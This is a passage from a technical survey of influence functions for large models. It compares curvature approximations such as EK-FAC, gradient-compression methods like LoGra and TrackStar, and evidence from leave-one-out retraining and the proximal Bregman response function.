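Wang and colleagues also tested whether the flat directions matter, using the digit and clothing images with a small λ of 0.0001. They kept only the part of s that lay in directions with curvature above a threshold, and lowered the threshold in stages from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS was markedly lower when they kept only the sharply curved directions. The solver converged in those directions first, and the LDS kept rising as it converged in the flatter ones. Heavy damping and early stopping therefore discard information that helps to predict retraining, at least on these two small datasets.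 Deng and colleagues, by contrast, report that accuracy falls considerably when λ is too small. Some of the loss they attribute to weak damping may really be solver error, because a small λ could make the equations harder to solve.

The same doubt applies to older comparisons in which LiSSA-based influence functions did badly, sometimes worse than the plain dot product of gradients. In principle LiSSA solves for the quantity that EK-FAC only approximates, so Wang and colleagues take its poor results as a sign that the solving was inaccurate. However, the accuracy of s does not always limit the result. On the clothing images, most of the benefit appeared only after averaging over several models, which suggests that random variation between training runs was the larger source of error. A better solver also does not reduce the work of finding the most influential examples for a query, which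 still requires a gradient for every training example under consideration.

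## Approximations that reach large language models

Influence scores are hard to compute for a large language model for two reasons. Accounting for the curvature with an iterative solver may take hundreds or thousands of steps for every query, and every training example to be ranked needs its own gradient. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, estimate that computing all these gradients takes about as much work as one pass of training, which often costs more than a million dollars at this scale. Saving the gradients for later queries is also impractical, because a single gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters fills 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

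### Two small matrices for each layer

The most widely used way to address the first problem is Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. It relies on the form of the gradient in linear layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. A linear layer multiplies its input a, a list of M numbers, by a weight matrix W to produce P outputs, s = Wa. If d is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is dᵢaⱼ, so the gradient for the whole layer is the outer product daᵀ. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the 8,192 numbers in a and d determine all 16.8 million entries of the gradient.

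K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. For the standard language-model loss, G equals the average of ggᵀ, where g is a gradient computed with a label drawn at random from the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true next word. Within one layer, each entry of G is therefore an average of products of the form aⱼaₗdᵢdₖ. K-FAC simplifies G in two steps:

1. It treats different layers as unrelated, which sets every entry of G that links two layers to zero. G then consists of one separate block per layer.
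2. It treats a layer's inputs as statistically independent of its output gradients. The average of aⱼaₗdᵢdₖ then becomes the average of aⱼaₗ times the average of dᵢdₖ.

After the second step, two small matrices describe the whole block: A, the average of aaᵀ, and S, the average of ddᵀ. The approximate block is their Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so a program only has to invert the two small matrices. To multiply a query gradient by the inverse, it arranges the layer's part of the gradient as a matrix V with the same shape as W and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

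For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the exact block has 16.8 million rows and columns, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill more than a petabyte. A and S have 16.8 million entries each and together take up about 134 megabytes. Inverting each one takes on the order of 4,096³, or 7 × 10¹⁰, operations, compared with 5 × 10²¹ for the exact block.

The independence assumption gives the wrong curvature when large inputs and large gradients tend to occur together. Suppose a layer has one input, a, and one output, with gradient d, and that a and d are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the other half. The true average of a²d² is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of d², both of which are 2, and gets 4.

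Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) removes this error. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives one direction in weight space for every weight in the layer. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC instead measures it by projecting the sampled gradients onto the direction and averaging the squares, which gives the correct 8 in the example. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, EK-FAC stores 50.3 million numbers, three times the number of weights. Damping just adds λ to each corrected eigenvalue. But EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions, so it is still inaccurate if the true principal directions of the curvature are different.

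In a language model, a linear layer processes every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a sequence, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. If the T terms were independent, the curvature would be T times that of a single token, and if they were identical it would be T² times. Grosse and colleagues expect some directions to be closer to the first case and others to the second. They estimate A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measure the corrected eigenvalues using the full sums, so the curvature along each stored direction accounts for dependence between tokens.

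### What each simplification costs in accuracy

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested these simplifications on networks small enough to allow exact calculation. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and computed influence scores with five versions of the curvature: the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the same matrix without links between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For each setting they retrained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds per half, or 5,000 runs, to obtain the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They also measured the error in the curvature by multiplying training gradients by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and checking how far the results were from the original gradients.

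More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss-Newton Hessian or better, followed by the version without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The LDS fell for every method as networks got deeper, and the gaps between methods narrowed as training approached convergence. The table shows how much each of the four steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total deterioration, for a network of depth 8 with 16 units per layer. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

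| Step | Share of added error: 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | Share of lost LDS: 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 3% | 0% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Factoring each layer (EK-FAC) | 30% | 27% | 51% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Uncorrected eigenvalues (K-FAC) | 60% | 58% | 41% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

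Hong and colleagues attribute most of the error and most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues. Their figures support this for the error after 10 and 100 epochs, but not for the LDS. Early in training, the switch to the Gauss-Newton Hessian accounted for only 4 per cent of the error but 72 per cent of the LDS loss. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the links between layers caused the largest LDS loss. The size of a curvature error is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms the ranking. Correcting the eigenvalues is still worthwhile because it avoids 18 to 39 per cent of the total LDS loss in this network and needs only one extra number per weight.

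The results may not carry over to language models. Hong and colleagues point out that very wide networks can behave more like linear functions of their parameters, which would make the Gauss-Newton Hessian more accurate. They also used networks without attention layers, applied no damping, and discarded every direction with curvature below 0.0001 without testing other thresholds. Wang and colleagues' solver ASTRA, which improves on the EK-FAC answer, gives the results some support because it also raised the LDS on larger networks, including GPT-2.

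### Influence scores at 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for four language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Until then, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. The researchers restricted the calculation to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters, and treated all other parameters, including those in the attention layers, as fixed. For the largest models, they also split the matrices within each layer into blocks to save memory. They set the damping λ for each layer to one tenth of that layer's average corrected eigenvalue.

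Fitting A, S and the corrected eigenvalues takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once per model. After that, each query needs only matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA, the stochastic series method, starts again for every query. EK-FAC also treats layers separately, so the score is a sum of one term per layer. These terms show where in the network an influence acts.

Grosse and colleagues checked the scores' accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the result of changing one example's weight in the training loss while keeping the model close to its trained parameters and predictions. EK-FAC scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA scores did, and better than plain dot products of gradients. The comparison covered several small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, for which they used five queries, but not the 52-billion-parameter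 model. The results support using EK-FAC in place of the slower LiSSA solver, but they do not show whether either method predicts the effect of retraining.

Each query still needed the gradients of all candidate training sequences. One remedy was to filter the training text with TF-IDF, a search technique that scores documents by the rare words they share with a query, and to compute gradients only for the best 10,000 matches. Filtering takes little computation, but it excludes any passage that influences the model without sharing the query's wording.

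The other remedy was to search unfiltered text and compute each training gradient once for many queries. This requires keeping every query's solution s = (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(q) in memory, and each solution is as large as the part of the model under study. Grosse and colleagues approximated each layer's part of s by a sum of 32 outer products. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The scores barely changed, and hundreds of queries fitted in memory at once. The researchers scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. This was a fraction of the pretraining data, so the search probably missed some of the most influential sequences.

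### Storing compressed gradients

A batch of queries that arrives later needs a new scan. To avoid this, other methods compress each training gradient to k numbers and store the result. If P is a matrix with k rows and one column per parameter, the influence score becomes

(P∇L(q))ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (P∇L(z))

The matrix to invert is now only k × k. The stored vectors P∇L(z) can be reused for every future query, so attribution becomes a search through a database of vectors. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, fills P with random numbers and estimates PHPᵀ from products of the compressed gradients. A random projection roughly preserves dot products if k is large enough.

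P itself becomes the obstacle in a large model. Choe and colleagues calculate that compressing the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would take a projection matrix of 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, needs about one gigabyte because it compresses the two factors of the gradient separately. For each token, it multiplies a by a small matrix Pᵢ and d by another, Pₒ, and then forms the outer product of the results:

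(Pₒd)(Pᵢa)ᵀ = Pₒ(daᵀ)Pᵢᵀ

The right-hand side is a compressed version of the full gradient, which the program never computes. Compressing the gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer to 64 by 64 takes two matrices with 262,144 entries each, while an unstructured P would have 69 billion entries.

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on the open language model Llama3-8B-Instruct, using a billion tokens of web text. The compressed gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. Once they were stored, LoGra scored about 79,000 pairs of training and query examples per second on one graphics processor, against 12 for EK-FAC, which had to recompute the gradients. This 6,500-fold difference depends heavily on batch size, since LoGra handled 256 queries at a time and EK-FAC only 4. When LoGra also handled 4, it scored 1,600 pairs per second, about 130 times as many as EK-FAC. EK-FAC would also benefit from the memory-saving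 technique that let Grosse and colleagues process hundreds of queries together.

TrackStar applies similar compression to an entire pretraining corpus. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of 365 million web passages, and indexed every passage. TrackStar processes each gradient in four steps:

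1. It divides each entry by that entry's typical size, which the training software had already estimated.
2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, using the same kind of two-sided random projection as LoGra.
3. It applies a curvature correction estimated partly from the training gradients and partly from the gradients of the queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of features that they all share, such as the wording of a question template.
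4. It rescales the vector to length 1.

The last step keeps long or unusual passages with large gradients from appearing near the top for every query. It also makes the score depend only on gradient direction, so the score no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change. Chang and colleagues found that these corrections matter more as the search grows. In a test of finding sentences that state a given fact, their version of TRAK scored 0.401 out of 1 with 300 distractors per query and 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences.

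The index of C4 took 87 terabytes, and Chang and colleagues could not make it more detailed because of memory limits. Results had begun to level off at 65,536 numbers per passage for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but were still improving for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### What compression loses

Choe and colleagues argue that projection discards little of importance. Each gradient can be written as a sum of components along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, each measured relative to the square root of the curvature σ in that direction. Each direction then contributes to the damped influence score in proportion to σ/(σ + λ), where λ is the damping term. With λ = 0.01, a direction with curvature 1 keeps 99 per cent of its contribution and one with curvature 0.0001 keeps 1 per cent. Damping already removes most of the contribution from the flattest directions, so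 a projection that drops them changes the score little.

This argument depends on λ. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a λ of 0.0001, directions with low curvature helped predict the results of retraining. The argument applies best to a projection designed to keep the sharply curved directions. Choe and colleagues tried one based on the eigenvectors of A and S, and it did better than random projection on two image datasets but not on GPT-2. For the larger language models, they used random projection, which also discards parts of the sharply curved directions.

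In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, with about 230,000 training examples. They also introduced LoRIF, a method that compresses the gradients further. A LoGra gradient for one layer is a small matrix, and LoRIF stores it as one or a few outer products. A 64 by 64 matrix has 4,096 entries, while a single outer product takes 128 numbers. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix, which would otherwise have as many rows and columns as the compressed gradient has entries. These savings allow a much less severe projection. They found that, for a given amount of storage, enlarging the projected matrix improved the LDS more than adding outer products did.

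| Method | Projection reduces each layer's gradient by | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | no projection | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, 32 outer products | 16 times | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 64 times | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 64 times | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoGra | 256 times | 0.21 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
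| LoRIF, 1 outer product | 16 times | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoGra | 1,024 times | 0.14 | 36 GiB | 16 seconds |
| Dot product of gradients | 64 times | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

Compressing gradients can make influence estimates much less accurate. LoGra's LDS was about a fifth lower than EK-FAC's when each layer's gradient was compressed by a factor of 64, and about two thirds lower at a factor of 1,024. The dot product did far worse than LoGra at the same level of compression, so the curvature correction is still valuable after projection.

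Experiments on the largest models use much stronger compression. Li and colleagues ran both methods on Apertus-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and 3.8 million examples from its fine-tuning data. LoGra compressed each layer's gradient by a factor of about 262,000 and still needed 1,815 GiB of storage. LoRIF's projection compressed it by a factor of only 4,096, and the stored factors took 1,335 GiB. Repeated retraining was impractical, so the researchers took one extra training step on each method's top-ranked examples and measured the rise in the probability of the query's text. The average rise was 0.39 per cent for LoRIF and 0.18 per cent for LoGra, so LoRIF's top-ranked examples were more useful to train on. The test did not measure the effect of removing those examples, and it did not include EK-FAC.

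The influence score equals the dot product of two transformed gradients, H⁻¹ᐟ²∇L(q) and H⁻¹ᐟ²∇L(z), with a damped H. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) look for the linear compression of the training gradients to k numbers that gives the smallest average error when each training example is paired with its worst-case query of a fixed size. They prove that the best compression keeps the k directions along which the transformed training gradients are largest on average. Their method, EOGP, approximates this for each layer. It uses EK-FAC to select a large set of candidate directions, finds the best k combinations of them from the training gradients, and stores only the sign of each resulting number along with one shared scale. Using one bit per number instead of 16 lets the same storage hold 16 times as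 many numbers.

On GPT-2, EOGP achieved a higher LDS with 96 kilobytes per example than competing compression methods, including LoGra and LoRIF, did with 1,536. Heo and colleagues also applied it to models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For the largest, it shrank each gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes. They judged accuracy at that scale by agreement with EK-FAC's ranking. On GPT-2, configurations that agreed better with EK-FAC also tended to have a higher LDS, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for agreement over the whole ranking and 0.95 for agreement near the top. Such agreement is a reasonable measure of what compression loses, but it cannot detect EK-FAC's own errors.

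### Models trained in stages

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, can produce gradients with fewer entries from the start. LoRA, a common technique, freezes a layer's original weights and trains a low-rank correction made of two thin matrices. With rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. DataInf, by Kwon and colleagues, approximates influence for such models with a closed-form expression, so it needs no iterative solver. Choe and colleagues point out that methods built on LoRA apply only to fine-tuning, whereas LoGra also works for pretraining data.

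Tracing a fine-tuned model's answer back to pretraining data is harder, because a pretraining example affects the final weights only through the point where fine-tuning starts. Grosse and colleagues left this problem open and studied pretrained models, even though some of their queries came from a fine-tuned assistant. A multi-stage influence function adds the missing link. One version assumes that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty (α/2)‖θ − θ_pre‖² for moving away from the pretrained weights θ_pre. If θ_pre shifts by a small Δ, setting the gradient to zero as before shows that the fine-tuned weights shift by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹Δ, where H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The score of a pretraining example is then

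∇L(q)ᵀ α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pre⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H_pre is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. Fine-tuning almost erases the influence in directions where its own loss curves much more sharply than α, and preserves it in directions that are flat for the fine-tuning data. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the choice of α is an assumption about how far the weights were free to move.

### Covariances instead of an inverse

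The local Bayesian influence function avoids the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single set of trained weights θ̂ with a probability distribution over the weights around it:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−[L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²)

Weights with a low training loss are more probable, and the term with γ keeps the distribution close to θ̂, much as damping does. If example z counts for slightly more, the distribution moves towards weights that give z a lower loss. The average query loss falls at a rate equal to the covariance of the two losses:

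Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ))

This has the same sign as the influence score. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together as the weights vary, training on z lowers the loss on the query.

The four-number example, with data 1, 2, 3 and 10 and loss ½(θ − z)², shows how the covariance relates to the classical formula. With γ = 0, the distribution of θ is a bell curve with mean 4 and variance ¼. The covariance between the losses on the 10 and on the query 1 is −4.5 + 0.03 = −4.47. The first term is the classical prediction of how removing the 10 changes the query's loss, and the second comes from the curvature of the two losses. The true change was −4. Kreer and colleagues show more generally that when the Hessian is invertible, the classical influence function is the leading term of the Bayesian one.

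For a neural network, they estimate the covariance by sampling:

1. Take a small gradient step on a random batch of training data, with a pull back towards θ̂.
2. Add random noise to the weights.
3. Compute the losses on all training examples and queries of interest at the new weights, and store them.
4. Repeat, then calculate the covariances from the stored losses.

The third step needs no gradients for individual examples. The method works for any differentiable network and covers the attention layers that Grosse and colleagues left out. It also produces scores for individual tokens with little extra computation, because the model already computes a loss for every token.

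In retraining tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian method matched EK-FAC's LDS within the margin of error on larger sets of training examples and did slightly better on smaller ones. Both beat TRAK and gradient similarity. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this network of 2 million parameters. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method had a lower LDS than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling well in language models.

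A speed test compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC on the Pythia language models, using 400 training sequences, 18 queries and 2,000 samples of the weights. On the largest models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster, mainly because it has no curvature matrices to fit. This advantage depends on having few training examples. Scanning 10 million sequences with 2,000 samples would take 20 billion forward passes, while EK-FAC needs one gradient per sequence for each batch of queries. The test did not measure accuracy. The sampling settings, including γ, are part of the score's definition, and there is no established way to choose them.

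### Methods compared

The table lists the largest setting in which researchers have run each method. The retraining checks described above used GPT-2 or smaller networks, so none of them reached these scales.

| Method | What it approximates | Main cost | Largest demonstrated scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Each layer's curvature, by two small matrices and corrected eigenvalues | New training gradients for every batch of queries | 52 billion parameters, at least 10 million sequences |
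| TRAK | Gradients, by random projection | A very large projection matrix | 8 billion parameters, 19.6 million sentences, in a version by Chang and colleagues |
| LoGra | Gradients, by separate projection of their two factors | 1,815 GiB of storage at the scale shown | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples, in tests by Li and colleagues |
| TrackStar | Directions of gradients, after projection and rescaling | 87 terabytes of storage | 8 billion parameters, 365 million passages |
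| LoRIF | Projected gradients, by a few outer products | 1,335 GiB of storage for the best result at the scale shown | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples |
| EOGP | Transformed gradients, by one bit per direction | 115.6 kilobytes per example at the scale shown | 32 billion parameters |
| Local Bayesian influence function | The effect of reweighting an example, by covariances of losses | A forward pass on every example for each sample of the weights | Pythia models, including one with 2.8 billion parameters; 400 sequences in the speed test |

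## Removing one training example and retraining

Better solvers and compression methods bring a computed score closer to the influence formula, but they don't show whether the formula predicts what a retrained model would do. In leave-one-out retraining tests, agreement between the predicted and actual effects has ranged from almost perfect to none.

The tests use two kinds of retraining. A cold start trains the network again from its initial weights without the chosen example. A warm start continues training from the finished weights without that example. Warm starts take much less computation, and most of the early tests used them.

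### Close agreement on small models

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression on handwritten digits, which satisfies the theory's assumptions. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The measured changes in loss closely matched the predictions. For a linear classifier whose loss has a kink, the unmodified formula greatly overestimated the changes. After they smoothed the kink in the calculation, the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.95. Pearson correlation, unlike rank correlation, measures how close the points lie to a straight line.

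On a convolutional network, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86, but the test was narrow. The network had only 2,616 parameters, fewer than the number of training images, and Koh and Liang used a tenth of the digits because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. They checked the 100 training images with the largest scores, and retrained from a warm start for 30,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in the original run. These choices make agreement more likely, because a small network has fewer flat directions, a short warm start keeps the weights near the point where the formula applies, and large predicted effects stand out more from noise.

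### Weaker agreement on larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the agreement extends to other networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because networks for it are small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then for another 7,500 steps with one example removed, and used the test flower with the highest loss as the query. The comparison covered the top sixth of the training examples.

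With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a network with one hidden layer of five units. Without weight decay it was 0.508, and the Hessian could not be inverted until Basu and colleagues added damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Errors in approximating the Hessian cannot explain these declines, because it was computed exactly.

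They then trained a convolutional network like Koh and Liang's on a tenth of the digits. Scores for the 100 top-ranked training images again agreed well with retraining, provided the network had weight decay. The agreement was much weaker for 100 images at the 30th percentile of the scores. Even for top-ranked images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

The next table shows their results for larger convolutional networks trained with weight decay, roughly from shallowest to deepest. Each figure is a rank correlation over the 40 top-ranked training images for a single query, the test image with either the highest or the median loss.

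| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The correlation declines fairly consistently with size, but weight decay doesn't consistently improve it. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 query, removing weight decay cut LeNet's correlation from 0.69 to 0.09 but raised ResNet18's from 0.42 to 0.69. Each figure comes from one query and 40 examples, so differences like these may be partly chance.

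Basu and colleagues' largest test used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, and a ResNet50 with 25.5 million parameters. For two test images, they removed each of the 50 top-ranked photographs in turn and continued training for two more passes through the data. Every correlation was below 0.15. They also continued training for two passes with nothing removed, and this alone lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679. A shift shared by all 50 retrained models would not affect the correlation, but if the shift varied between runs, that variation could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million.

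### Doubts about the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. Larger networks still did badly. Of the networks they trained on digits and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected one had a significant correlation.

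Epifano and colleagues argued that the test was flawed. In one comparison, two sets of predictions both had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the measured changes, although only one set matched the changes closely. They also questioned warm starts. When they continued training on Iris, the test loss settled smoothly, but on the digits it fluctuated, which suggests that the network had left the minimum it started from. They concluded that the low correlations are not evidence that influence functions are inaccurate, though by the same reasoning a high correlation would not show that the functions are accurate.

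Cold starts avoid this problem but add randomness. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) found in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* a rank correlation of only 0.037 between the leave-one-out results of digit classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Averaging over many runs reduces the random error, but halving it takes about four times as many models, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022).

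### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between influence scores and retraining into five parts. They started with cold-start retraining and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate:

1. The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained weights instead of the untrained ones. In a network with many equally good minima, the two starting points usually lead to different ones.
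2. The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λI to the Hessian has the same effect as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖² for moving away from the trained weights θ_s.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from stopping training early. A warm start then moves the weights even if the researcher removes nothing, while an influence function is supposed to isolate the effect of the removal.
4. The linearization error comes from treating the network's outputs as linear functions of its weights and the loss as a quadratic function of the outputs.
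5. The solver error comes from solving the resulting equations only approximately.

Bae and colleagues call only the last two "errors" because they see the three gaps as differences between the effects that influence functions and retraining measure, not as mistakes in the calculation. The distinction matters when comparing solvers. Koh and Liang had reported that the stochastic solver LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradients, but Bae and colleagues found that the software had used a different damping term λ for each, so the two solvers were estimating different quantities.

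### The proximal Bregman response function

If the three gaps are not errors, there should be some procedure whose result influence functions do approximate. Bae and colleagues' candidate is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the benchmark that Grosse and colleagues used for EK-FAC. For a training example z, it gives the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ_s, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²

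Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on training input xᵢ, and θ_s are the weights when training stopped, whether or not it had converged.

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. It measures them with the Bregman divergence, which for new outputs y, old outputs y_s and the label t is

D(y, y_s) = L(y, t) − L(y_s, t) − ∇L(y_s, t)ᵀ(y − y_s)

The divergence is the height of the loss at y above its tangent line at y_s. It is zero when the outputs have not changed, and it is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs. For the loss ½(y − t)², it simplifies to ½(y − y_s)², which does not depend on the label t. Minimising this term is like training on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels.

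The second term rewards a higher loss on z, which pushes the model to unlearn that example. Its weight of 1/n matches the example's share of the original training loss. The third term is the damping penalty, which keeps the weights near θ_s.

Without the second term, θ_s is already a minimum, because the other two terms are zero there and never negative. The PBRF therefore satisfies the zero-gradient condition of the classical derivation even when training stopped early. Its curvature at θ_s is exactly G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The part of the Hessian that G leaves out is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, and for the Bregman divergence that slope is zero at θ_s. *Steering by Influence* (2026) justifies its scores with this result, treating the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence on the PBRF rather than an approximation to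 influence on the ordinary training loss.

The earlier dataset of 100 numbers, with 25 copies each of 1, 2, 3 and 10, shows how much the PBRF and retraining can differ. The loss is ½(θ − z)², so full training would end at the mean, 4. Suppose training stopped early, at θ = 1.5, and we remove one of the 10s.

| Calculation | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Warm start without the 10, run to convergence | +2.439 |
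| Same, minus the change from continuing with all 100 numbers | −0.061 |
| PBRF, λ = 0 | −0.0859 |
| Influence formula, λ = 0 | −0.0850 |
| PBRF, λ = 1 | −0.0427 |
| Influence formula, λ = 1 | −0.0425 |

Removing a large number should lower θ, but retraining from a warm start raises it, because almost all of the change comes from finishing the training. The influence formula gives the right sign and a value within about 1 per cent of the PBRF. Both values differ by about 40 per cent from the actual effect of removal once training finishes, because they use the example's gradient at θ = 1.5 instead of θ = 4. Raising λ from 0 to 1 halves both values but does not affect retraining.

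### How closely influence scores match the PBRF

Bae and colleagues trained models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer, deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time, and measured how much each of the five steps changed the model's outputs on the training data. The table gives the average distances for four of the models.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
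|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnoses | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The three gaps account for most of the distance in every neural network here. However, the distances do not show how much each part harms a ranking, because a shift common to all 20 retrained models adds to the distance without changing their order. The small linearization errors are also weaker evidence than they look, because the PBRF keeps the model close to where it started, so even a method that predicted no change might have a small error.

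The correlations are better evidence of accuracy. Influence scores had a Pearson correlation with retraining of 0.999 for logistic regression and 0.03 for a small fully connected network, but that network's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the PBRF. The table shows a similar comparison for five networks trained on a tenth of the digits, with the Pearson correlation first and the rank correlation second.

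| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.22, 0.35 | −0.55, 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.25 | −0.19, 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.16, −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98, 0.77 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.45, −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.02, 0.09 | 0.09, −0.06 |

With only 20 deleted examples, these figures are imprecise. Two unrelated lists of 20 numbers have a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44 about one time in 20, so most of the retraining results are compatible with no relationship. The PBRF results are clearly stronger, but LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 is far below its Pearson correlation of 0.93. A few examples with large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the rest are poorly ranked.

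The deleted examples were also chosen at random, whereas Koh and Liang, and Basu and colleagues, mostly removed the top-ranked examples. Most random examples have small effects, which are harder to predict and to distinguish from noise. The difference between 0.86 and 0.03 therefore reflects the choice of examples as well as the choice of network.

Bae and colleagues used the fully connected network to examine what affects the size of each part. More training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the PBRF became easier to approximate but further from retraining. Wider networks had smaller linearization errors, and depth had no strong effect on any part.

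Another retraining test corrects for early stopping. It continues training two copies of the network, one with the example and one without, and adds the difference between their weights to the original weights. Across four datasets, influence scores had Pearson correlations of 0.05 to 0.44 with the results of ordinary warm-start retraining, and 0.52 to 0.92 with those of the corrected test. Influence functions can therefore predict the effect of removing an example in small networks, provided that the test excludes the weight changes that further training causes anyway.

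### How long a prediction stays valid

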